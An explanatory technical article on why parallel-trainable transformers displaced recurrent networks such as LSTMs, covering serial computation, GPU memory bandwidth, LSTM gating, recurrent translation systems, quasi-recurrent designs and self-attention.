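# Why parallel training displaced recurrent networks, and what would bring recurrence back

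## Recurrence, parallelism and the limits of a chip

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one position at a time. It carries a summary of what came before, called the hidden state, from each position to the next. By the mid-2010s RNNs led the field in language modelling and machine translation, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses gates to control what the hidden state keeps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, which doesn't carry a hidden state from one position to the next. Within a few years the transformer was the standard design for large language models.

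The usual explanation for why transformers displaced RNNs has more to do with hardware than with language. Unlike an RNN, a transformer can process every position of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) attributes the transformer's success largely to this, and the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) call parallelisability the Achilles' heel of RNNs. Several designs called recurrent have appeared since, and they differ greatly in how they relate to this problem.

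### Predicting the next token

A sequence model takes items in order and computes something at each position. A language model is a sequence model for text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given "so long and thanks for", it should assign a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

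At each position in the training text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

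### Why each step waits for the one before

An RNN computes its hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$ from the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Jurafsky and Martin introduce the subject with the simplest version, $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t)$. The weight matrices $U$ and $W$ are the same at every position, and $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each element of the sum. A third matrix turns $h_t$ into the probabilities for the next token.

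After three tokens, the state is $h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$, which must be evaluated from the inside out. If the text is already known, a chip can compute $Wx_t$ for all positions together, but it cannot compute $Uh_{t-1}$ until it has $h_{t-1}$. A serial step is a computation that cannot start until the previous one has finished. An RNN needs 1,000 serial steps to process a text of 1,000 tokens, and adding chips does not reduce that number.

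Training then needs a second pass, to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The state $h_t$ affects the loss twice over, through the prediction at position $t$ and through $h_{t+1}$, which feeds every later prediction. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss at position $t$ and $\delta_t$ for the derivative of the total loss with respect to $h_t$. Then

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + \left(\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\top} \delta_{t+1}$$

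so $\delta_t$ waits for $\delta_{t+1}$, and the calculation runs from the end of the text back to the start. This is backpropagation through time. The 1,000-token text now costs 1,000 steps forward and 1,000 back before the weights change once.

The backward pass also needs the hidden states from the forward pass. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) gives the memory needed to store them as the size of the state times the number of texts times their length. Recovering each state from the one after it doesn't work, because rounding errors grow exponentially. A workable compromise is to store a state only every $\sqrt{T}$ positions, for a text of length $T$, and recompute the states in between.

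Once the forward pass has computed all the states, the backward equation for $\delta_t$ is linear in $\delta_{t+1}$, and linear steps can be combined. *Parallel Complexity of Forward and Backward Propagation* shows that a one-layer RNN's backward pass can therefore, in principle, take a number of parallel steps that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The forward pass has no such general shortcut, because it applies the nonlinear function $g$ at every position.

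### Known text and unknown text

When a language model trains on an existing text, the correct history is available at every position. Training usually uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model that history regardless of what it predicted, so no prediction depends on an earlier one. An RNN must still compute its states in order because each state depends on the one before it, which is why Vaswani and colleagues wrote that recurrence "precludes parallelization within training examples".

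A transformer removes the obstacle by not making each state depend on the last. Instead, each position looks up information from earlier positions directly, through an operation called attention. *Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, describes how this works. The model packs all the token vectors of a text into one matrix, compares every position with every other in a single matrix multiplication, and masks out comparisons with later positions so that it cannot use the tokens it has to predict. Computing the predictions for all positions of a known text at the same time is called parallel training. Layers still run one after another, but the number of serial steps in a layer no longer grows with the text. Vaswani and colleagues count on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for attention over $n$ tokens with vectors of width $d$, and $nd^2$ for a recurrent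 layer. When $n$ exceeds $d$, the transformer therefore does more arithmetic, though in fewer serial steps.

During generation, unlike in training, the text does not exist yet, so the model must produce the first token before it can process the second. Aalto University's course page *Transformers* notes that parallel training does not remove this dependency. Some models predict several tokens per step, which reduces the number of sequential steps but does not eliminate them.

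If one layer's work at one position counts as one step, a 24-layer transformer training on a 1,000-token text needs 24 serial steps for the forward pass. In an RNN with the same number of layers, the second layer can start on the first token while the first layer moves on to the second token, so the forward pass needs 1,023 serial steps. When generating the same text one token at a time, both models need 24,000, because each token must pass through every layer before the next can begin. The transformer's advantage in serial steps is therefore limited to training and prompt processing, where the tokens are already available.

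### What the chip is good at

Serial steps would matter less if the chip were fully busy during each one. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for this work, has many small processors, a little fast memory close to them and a large main memory further away. Its arithmetic rate, in operations per second, and its memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, limit how fast it can work. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind researchers' online book *How To Scale Your Model*, lists NVIDIA's H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

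The chip can do nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte moved. If that number is below about 300, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. Above that, the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the program runs.

A square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, at two bytes per number, fills 134 megabytes. Multiplying it by a single vector takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 134 million operations. An H100 needs 40 microseconds to fetch the matrix and about 0.14 microseconds to do the arithmetic. Multiplying the matrix by another of the same size takes 8,192 times as many operations but only three times the memory traffic, because the chip reads two matrices and writes one. The arithmetic then takes about 1.1 milliseconds and the traffic 0.12 milliseconds, so memory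 no longer limits the speed, and the chip does 8,192 times the work in about 28 times the time. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the intensities, in operations per byte, as below 1 for any matrix times a vector and 2,730 for this product of two matrices.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a training run actually uses. A run made up of such vector products would reach about a third of one per cent. No run reaches 100%; according to *How To Scale Your Model*, an H100 usually reaches at most 80–85% of its advertised peak.

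When an RNN trains on one text, $Uh_{t-1}$ is a matrix times a vector. The standard remedy is batching, which runs $B$ texts side by side so that their state vectors form a matrix and one fetch of $U$ serves them all. As long as $B$ is small next to the dimensions of $U$, the intensity is roughly $B$, so an H100 needs about 300 texts in step with one another. A transformer also needs about 300 tokens for its weight matrices, but they can all come from the same text, so a single 1,000-token text is enough. The RNN needs 300 different texts and has to store the hidden states of each, which is why memory limits batching as texts get longer. This arithmetic assumes that the chip fetches $U$ from main memory at every step. The problem is less severe if the weights are small enough to stay in the fast memory close to the processors. In both cases, batching adds work to each serial step without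 reducing the number of steps.

The threshold has also risen over time, putting low-intensity work at a greater disadvantage. It was about 139 for NVIDIA's older V100, and Modal, a cloud computing company, notes that the highest threshold rose again with each of the Ampere, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell generations.

### Four things called recurrence

Whether recurrence has come back since 2017 depends on which of four designs the word refers to. The designs differ in how well their training can be parallelized, and RNNs were displaced because theirs parallelized poorly.

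The RNN and the LSTM both compute the state at each token as a nonlinear function of the previous state.

A linear state across tokens follows the rule $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ may depend on the input but not on the state. Two steps together give

$$h_2 = A_2A_1h_0 + A_2b_1 + b_2$$

which is again a matrix times the old state plus a vector. So one processor can merge steps 1 and 2 while another merges 3 and 4, then the pairs merge into fours, and 1,000 positions need about ten rounds. This is a parallel scan. *Rational Transductors* (2026) uses one forwards for the states and another in reverse for the gradients, which come out the same as those of step-by-step backpropagation. Merging is not free, since it multiplies whole matrices where the plain recurrence only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Mamba, a well-known state space model, is of the linear kind.

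A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly in depth. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as $h_{r+1} = F(h_r)$, which resembles the RNN's, but $r$ counts passes through the layers rather than positions in the text. All tokens can go through a given pass together, so training stays parallel along the text.

In token-to-token feedback, a hidden state from a high layer at one token enters lower layers at the next. Writers on AI often call this neuralese when the state carries reasoning. Many such designs must run token by token even when the full training text is known (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*). With feedback from the top layer to the bottom, training requires as long a chain of sequential computation as generation.

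The same imaginary model, with 24 layers and a known text of 1,000 tokens, gives these chains for one forward pass:

| Design | Longest chain of serial steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 24 |
| Layers repeated in depth (all 24, four times) | 96 |
| Linear state across tokens | about 240 |
| Nonlinear state across tokens | 1,023 |
| Feedback from top layer to bottom, token to token | 24,000 |

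The steps differ in size, so these figures are not running times. The important comparison is how they grow with the length of the text. When the text doubles in length, the first two figures do not change, the linear one gains a single round per layer, and the last two roughly double.

Mozer and colleagues reserve the term "recurrence step" for a dependency that rules out parallel training along the sequence. Taken literally, that would exclude both looped transformers and linear states, though their own table of recurrent architectures lists both. The definition is strict for a reason, since some problems may require this kind of dependency. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems such as mathematical reasoning and physical simulation need dependent steps that no amount of parallel hardware can replace. If so, a design that trains quickly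 because it has few serial steps gives up some ability to solve these problems.

### Serial steps written out as text

An ordinary transformer can get more serial steps, without any change to its design, by writing out a chain of thought before it answers. The model runs through all its layers to produce each token, then feeds that token back into the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 24,000 serial steps for the 24-layer model. Mozer and colleagues describe this as a way of sending signals from deep layers back to shallow ones.

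Written reasoning carries little information per token. The original transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, so each token could carry at most about 15 bits, while the hidden vector behind it held 512 numbers (1,024 in the larger version). Recurrent feedback from one token to the next would pass on the vector itself. But written reasoning has a major practical advantage, because a transformer can train on all of its tokens in parallel once they exist, even though they have to be written one at a time.

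## 1997 to 2016: LSTMs at their height and the cost of working step by step

Before the speed of RNNs became a concern, researchers struggled to make them learn across long gaps. In the backward pass, the training signal for an early state is multiplied by one factor $\partial h_{t+1}/\partial h_t$ for every position it crosses. After 100 positions, about 0.003% of the signal is left if each factor shrinks it by 10%, and it grows nearly 14,000-fold if each factor enlarges it by 10%. The shrinking case, called the vanishing gradient problem, makes it very hard for a network to learn that one word depends on another a hundred words earlier.

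Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed the LSTM as a remedy. It adds a memory cell $c_t$ to the hidden state $h_t$, and controls access to the cell with gates. In the form that became standard, one step is

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
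c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates, and $\tilde{c}_t$ holds the new values that might be added to the cell.

### What the gates do for the gradient

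On the direct route from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, the derivative is the forget gate $f_t$. A gate held at 0.99 leaves 37% of the training signal after 100 positions, and a gate held at 1 leaves all of it. The network can therefore learn how long the signal should last for each element of the cell. The signal can still shrink or grow on another route, which runs through $h_{t-1}$ and the gates.

The input gate scales what enters the cell. When it is close to 0, the current token hardly changes the stored value, and hardly any of the cell's gradient reaches that token. The output gate scales what leaves the cell. When it is close to 0, an error in the prediction at position $t$ sends almost no gradient into the cell, so training doesn't disturb a stored value because of a prediction that didn't use it.

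The 1997 version had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing $f_t$ at 1. *Long Short-Term Memory* reports that the network could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. On a continuous stream of input, however, the cell state can grow without limit because nothing resets it. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the forget gate so the network could learn to reset itself, and solved continual tasks on which the original LSTM had failed.

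These changes made learning easier but added computation to each step. An LSTM step has eight matrix products, compared with two in a simple RNN, and four of the eight need $h_{t-1}$. For given gates, the cell update is a linear function of $c_{t-1}$, and linear steps can be merged. But the gates depend on $h_{t-1}$ through full matrices, so they can't be computed until the previous step has finished.

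### Translation, and the machines it took

The best-known successes came in translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM, the encoder, to read an English sentence and another, the decoder, to produce the French translation from the encoder's final state. An ensemble of five models scored 34.81 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. A phrase-based system, which assembles translations from a large table of phrase pairs, scored 33.30 on the same test. Even with gates, LSTMs still had difficulty with long gaps between related words. Reversing the order of the English words, which put the start of the source sentence next to the start of the translation, raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6.

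Each model had four layers of 1,000 cells and 384 million weights. One GPU processed about 1,700 words per second, which was too slow, so the team gave each layer its own GPU and spread the output vocabulary over four more. Together, the eight GPUs processed 6,300 words per second, 3.7 times the speed of one. Training made 7.5 passes over about 650 million words and took around ten days, when it would have taken about 33 days at the single-GPU speed.

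Squeezing a whole sentence into one fixed-size state was an obvious weak point. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the encoder's state $h_j$ at every source word instead. Before producing the $i$-th word of the translation, the decoder computes a weighted average of them,

$$v_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and depend on how well $h_j$ matches the decoder's previous state $s_{i-1}$. This is attention, added here to an RNN with a simpler gated unit than the LSTM's. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75. On test sentences without unknown words, a version trained for longer scored 36.15, slightly ahead of the phrase-based system Moses at 35.63.

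Attention shortened the path between distant words, but the decoder still had to compute its states one at a time, because the attention weights depend on $s_{i-1}$ and the decoder's next state depends on $v_i$. Attention also added computation. On the same type of GPU, the model without attention made 600,000 updates in 108 hours, while the model with attention made 288,000 in 111 hours, though part of the difference comes from the second model's encoder, which reads the sentence in both directions.

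Google then built a production system on these ideas. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes GNMT, which had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers of 1,024 LSTM units each. Plain LSTM stacks trained very poorly beyond eight layers, so the team added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give the gradient a short path through the stack. Training on 36 million English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 NVIDIA K80 GPUs, which ran 12 copies of the model on eight GPUs each. A single model reached 38.95 BLEU. In human ratings of fairly simple sentences taken out of context, GNMT made about 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system.

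The serial chain strongly constrained GNMT's design. Wu and colleagues put successive layers on different GPUs, so that a layer could start on the first word while the one below moved on to the second. A layer that reads in both directions breaks this arrangement, because the layer above must wait for both passes to end, so they made only the bottom encoder layer bidirectional. They also computed attention from the bottom decoder layer, since using the top one would have removed all parallelism from the decoder. Generating translations of 6,003 sentences took 3,028 seconds on a GPU but 1,322 on the two CPUs in the same machine. The team blamed this partly on having to move data between the GPU and its host at every step. Google's own TPU chip, with 8-bit arithmetic, took 384 seconds.

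### One LSTM layer on an H100

Take an LSTM layer of width 4,096 running on an H100. Its four recurrent matrices, $U_i$, $U_f$, $U_o$ and $U_c$, have 4,096 rows and columns each:

$$4 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 67 \text{ million weights}, \qquad 67 \text{ million} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 134 \text{ MB}$$

That is as many numbers as in the previous section's 8,192-wide matrix, so at every position the chip again takes about 40 microseconds to read the weights and about 0.136 microseconds to multiply them by the state of one text. It has to advance $40/0.136 \approx 295$ texts together to keep its arithmetic units busy for the whole 40 microseconds.

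For texts of 1,000 tokens, the recurrent half of one layer's forward pass takes at least 40 milliseconds, whether the chip is processing one text or 295. Throughput therefore rises from at most 25,000 tokens per second with one text to at most about 7.4 million with 295. But saving the three gates, $\tilde{c}_t$, $c_t$ and $h_t$ at every position for the backward pass takes 49 kilobytes per token, or 14.5 gigabytes for the larger batch. For five such layers, these saved values alone would nearly fill the H100's 80 gigabytes.

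The other half of the layer, the products with $x_t$, avoids these problems because the chip can compute them in advance for many positions at once. This is the easiest remedy, and most implementations use some form of it.

### Filling an idle chip

In 2016 a typical LSTM program fell far short of even the limits above. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016), in *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, started from a version that launched a separate small program on the GPU for every matrix product, addition and $\sigma$. With four layers of width 512 and a batch of 64, it ran at less than 10% of the peak of an NVIDIA M40. They applied six cumulative changes and measured the time for one layer to advance by one position in the forward pass.

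| Change | Microseconds | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 777 | 1.0× |
| Join the four products that share an input into one | 400 | 1.9× |
| Run the input product and the state product side by side | 280 | 2.8× |
| Fuse all element-by-element operations into one program | 146 | 5.3× |
| Rearrange the weight matrices in advance | 125 | 6.2× |
| Compute the input half for two positions at a time | 119 | 6.5× |
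| Run the layers in a staggered wave | 70 | 11.1× |

Fusing helps because each separate program takes time to launch and has to write its result to main memory for the next one to read back. Precomputing the input half gave surprisingly little speedup here and slowed things down at many other batch sizes. A bigger input product is more efficient, but the recurrent part may have to wait for it.

The staggered wave uses GNMT's arrangement on a single chip. The active cells form a diagonal that moves across the grid of layers and positions. The M40 has 24 processors, and one of these matrix products split into only 16 blocks of work, which left room to run another layer at the same time. After all six changes, throughput works out to about two-thirds of the chip's peak, counting only the matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA put the methods into version 5 of cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines,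 which became the baseline for later comparisons.

The 4,096-wide LSTM would gain much less when processing a single text, because it spends its time reading weights, and a second layer running alongside would compete for the same memory bandwidth. Appleyard and colleagues noted that they had not taken advantage of the fact that every step uses the same weights. They thought the weights could be kept in faster memory between steps, but warned that space was limited and that the programming model for NVIDIA's chips did not guarantee this would work.

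### Keeping the weights on the chip

In *Persistent RNNs*, Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) at Baidu kept the recurrent matrix in the registers of an NVIDIA Titan X, the small memories that feed its arithmetic units directly. Each of the chip's 24 processors loads 48 rows of the matrix at the start and keeps them for the whole sequence. At every step, each processor reads the full previous state, computes its 48 elements of the new one and waits for the other 23 processors.

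Synchronising the processors was the hard part. The usual way is to end the program and launch another, which empties the registers and takes six to ten times as long as the arithmetic of a step. The team wrote its own barrier to avoid this. With a batch of four, throughput rose from 0.099 to 2.8 trillion operations per second, or from under 2% of the chip's peak to about 46%.

A small batch also saves memory. The team trained speech recognisers on recordings of up to 3,000 steps. With a batch of 64, the stored states of a single 1,760-unit layer took 1.3 gigabytes, while its recurrent weights took only 12 megabytes. This memory use had limited the team to about nine layers. With four recordings per GPU, they could train networks of over 100 layers. In a series where every layer had the same width, word error rates fell from 35.7% with 8 recurrent layers to 27.2% with 88. But the deeper networks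 also had about ten times as many weights, and when the team held the number of weights fixed, accuracy peaked at around 56 layers.

Small batches per chip also let more chips share one training run. Diamos and colleagues found that the number of passes over the data needed to reach a given loss stayed about constant up to a total batch of 512 to 1,024, then rose sharply. Later work calls this threshold the critical batch size. A run with 64 recordings per GPU reaches it at 8 to 16 GPUs, while a run with four per GPU reaches it at 128 to 256. The team's program scaled almost linearly to 128 GPUs.

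The method is limited by the size of the registers. The Titan X could hold about 5.5 megabytes of weights, enough for a simple RNN layer of 1,152 units at 32 bits per weight. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices, so the same space holds a layer only half as wide. The 4,096-wide LSTM needs 134 megabytes, about 24 times the space available. *Sparse Persistent RNNs* eased this limit by deleting most of the weights, which let models more than five times as large fit on a GPU. At a width of 2,304, with a batch of four and 30% of the weights remaining, its method ran over six times faster than the next best. Processors built around much larger on-chip memories came later.

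### Taking the matrix out of the loop

The remaining remedy was to change the network. In the quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN) of Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, the gates and the new material $z_t$ depend only on the current input and a few before it. The chip can compute them for the whole text at once, and the only thing left to do in order is

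$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t$$

At width 4,096, each step now handles a few 8-kilobyte vectors, whereas an LSTM step reads 134 megabytes of recurrent weights. The processors also don't have to wait for one another, because no element of the state affects any other within the layer.

How much this helps depends largely on the batch size. For a layer of 320 units and sequences of 512 steps, the QRNN was 16.9 times as fast as cuDNN's LSTM with a batch of 8, 6.4 times with 32 and only 1.3 times with 256. These figures are for inference, but Bradbury and colleagues report similar speedups for training. They fit the arithmetic of the H100 example, since an LSTM can use the chip nearly as well as a QRNN when it has enough independent texts, which the QRNN doesn't need. On film reviews, with a batch of 24, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 150 seconds with the QRNN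 and 480 with the LSTM. In character-level translation from German to English, an epoch took 1.0 hours instead of 4.2. The QRNN was at least as accurate in both cases, and its translation score was 19.4 BLEU, compared with 16.5 for the LSTM.

*Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) made a smaller cut. Its simple recurrent unit (SRU) keeps a link from the old state to the forget gate, but with a vector in place of the matrix:

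$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + v_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f)$$

Each element of SRU's gate uses only the matching element of the old state. The recurrence is still nonlinear and runs in order, but the elements are independent, and the work per step grows with the width instead of its square. On small classification tasks, SRU ran 5 to 9 times as fast as cuDNN's LSTM. Its speed advantage was much smaller on Enwik8, a character-level language modelling test. With six-layer models of equal size and a batch size of 128, SRU took 28 minutes per epoch and the LSTM took 48. SRU also predicted the text better, at 1.30 bits per character against the LSTM's 1.38.

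The paper concedes that a single SRU layer can probably represent less than an LSTM layer, but argues that extra layers make up for it. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a three-layer LSTM found the exact answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 70.2% for three SRU layers and 71.4% for six. The six SRU layers still took less than a third of the LSTM's time. These were small models on tasks that a few layers could handle, so the results are weak evidence about what a large language model would lose.

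Removing the remaining link between state and gates lowered the six-layer SRU's SQuAD score by just 0.3 points. *FastFusionNet* (2019) uses SRU in this form, where the gates depend only on the input and the recurrence is linear. The steps of such a recurrence don't have to run in order. In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), Martin and Cundy used a parallel scan to speed up several networks of this kind by up to nine times.

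## 2017 to 2022: The transformer removes the time loop, and scale makes the choice permanent

By 2017, recurrent networks could train quickly if they gave up most of the connection between consecutive steps. The transformer removed that connection entirely and kept attention, which RNN translators had used to supplement recurrence. In Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's translator, the decoder used its previous state to determine which source words to read, so it had to do the lookups in order. In a transformer, the lookup at each position depends only on the layer below, whose outputs the chip has already computed for every position.

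### Self-attention, step by step

A self-attention layer receives a vector $x_i$ for each position $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The queries and keys determine which positions the layer reads from, and it reads the values at those positions.

The layer first scores every pair of positions by the dot product of a query and a key:

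$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of elements in a query. In a language model, or in the decoder of a translator, a causal mask then replaces $s_{ij}$ with $-\infty$ wherever position $j$ comes after position $i$. Finally, the layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

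Masked positions get a weight of 0, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Suppose the third position in a text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first three positions. Its weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and every later position has a weight of 0. The first position can read only from itself.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the elements of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance $d_k$, so with 64 elements a typical unscaled score would be around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave almost no gradient to learn from, because nearly all the weight falls on one position.

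Attention for a whole text is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k} + M)V$. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, $M$ is the mask, and softmax converts each row of scores to weights separately. Most of the computation is in two large matrix products.

The smaller of the two original transformers ran eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with queries of 64 elements. A single head with 512 elements took about the same amount of computation and scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention does not account for word order, so the model adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token vector to mark the token's position. None of these operations depends on the same layer's output at another position.

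### Work, serial operations and path length

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the alternatives on three measures. Here $n$ is the length of the text, $d$ the width of the vectors, and $k$ the number of neighbouring positions a convolution combines. All entries are orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Work per layer | Serial operations | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
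| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |
| Self-attention within a neighbourhood of $r$ positions | $r n d$ | constant | $n/r$ |

The path length is the number of steps a signal must take to get from one position to another. The training signal can shrink at every step, so a long path can worsen the vanishing gradient problem. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the signal may have to cross 999 steps of an RNN. A stack of convolutions with $k = 3$ needs about seven layers to connect the two ends if each layer skips over more positions than the one before, and over 300 if the layers don't skip any. Self-attention connects the two ends in one step.

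At sentence length, self-attention also takes little compute. With 50 tokens and a width of 512, $n^2d$ is about a tenth of $nd^2$. That comparison somewhat understates the transformer's compute because it leaves out the products that create the queries, keys and values, which also take on the order of $nd^2$ operations. The quadratic term becomes a problem on long texts, and generation also requires the model to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

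The table separates two advantages that people often conflate. A constant number of serial operations suits parallel chips, while a short path between positions makes learning easier on any chip. Convolutional networks have the first advantage but only part of the second, so they offer a rough test of how much parallelism helped by itself.

### Translation scores and their cost

Two convolutional translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, had already removed the time loop from training. Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with both, and with a version of Google's GNMT that reinforcement learning had improved slightly.

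| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training cost, English–German | Training cost, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

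The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs and beat GNMT by 2.7 BLEU points on English–German translation, with a seventh of the training compute. The big transformer beat GNMT by 1.9 points on English–French with a sixth of the compute.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the big transformer, eight P100s ran for 3.5 days at an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second each, which gives $2.3 \times 10^{19}$. For GNMT, 96 K80s ran for six days at 2.8 trillion, which gives $1.4 \times 10^{20}$. If an RNN leaves half of a chip idle, this method counts operations as if the idle half were working too. The estimates therefore reflect both how much computation a model needs to learn and how well it uses the chip.

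ConvS2S's results suggest that parallel training alone wasn't enough to displace recurrent networks. The model could process all positions of a training text at once, yet on English–French it took slightly more computation to train than GNMT and scored only half a point higher. When Chen, Firat and colleagues retrained it for *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), it processed more examples per second on each GPU than the big transformer (80 compared with 50), but it needed 62 passes over the English–French data, while the transformer needed about eight. Training ConvS2S took 438 hours on 32 GPUs, while the transformer took 120 hours on 16 and scored 1.2 points higher. The team did little tuning of ConvS2S on this task because it trained so slowly, so a better setup might have narrowed the gap.

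### An RNN with the transformer's training techniques

The transformer arrived with training techniques that did not depend on removing recurrence. Chen and colleagues, a Google team that included developers of both GNMT and the transformer, applied them to an LSTM translator. Their model, RNMT+, had six encoder layers that all read the sentence in both directions, and eight decoder layers. It used several attention heads, rescaled the values inside each LSTM cell to keep training stable (layer normalisation), and was trained to make slightly less confident predictions (label smoothing). During training, all copies of the model updated their weights together, whereas GNMT's copies had updated independently.

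A year after *Attention Is All You Need*, an RNN could still match a transformer at translating sentences. RNMT+ scored 41.00 on English–French, compared with 40.73 for the big transformer, and 28.49 on English–German, compared with 27.94. GNMT without reinforcement learning had scored 38.95 and 24.67. On English–French, updating the copies together added 1.3 points to RNMT+'s score, label smoothing 0.7 and multiple heads 0.6. Without layer normalisation, training broke down for both RNMT+ and the transformer.

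RNMT+ needed more chips than the transformer. It required slightly less arithmetic per example, 28.1 billion operations in the forward pass against 31.2 billion, but each GPU processed only 30 examples per second, compared with the transformer's 50. Each GPU therefore did about 1.85 times as much arithmetic per second when training the transformer. RNMT+ made up the difference by using 32 GPUs instead of 16, and both models took about 120 hours to train on English–French. In this comparison, processing the positions in a text in parallel roughly halved the chip time without improving translation quality.

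Chen and colleagues also mixed the two designs. A transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12 on English–French, and the reverse combination scored 39.92. They concluded that the transformer was better at encoding the source sentence and the LSTM better at generating the translation, where a running state helps. Language models generate text as a decoder does, so this result might have favoured recurrent ones.

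But translation was an easy case for an RNN. Sentences are short, so few serial steps separate one end from the other. RNMT+ also had attention over every source word, so its state didn't have to hold the whole sentence. A plain LSTM language model has no attention, so its state must hold everything it needs from the earlier text.

### Longer texts and equal budgets

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) tested this harder case at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web pages, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. They compared models with equal numbers of weights, so chip speed did not affect the result. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. One would expect this if a fixed-size state loses information that attention can still look up.

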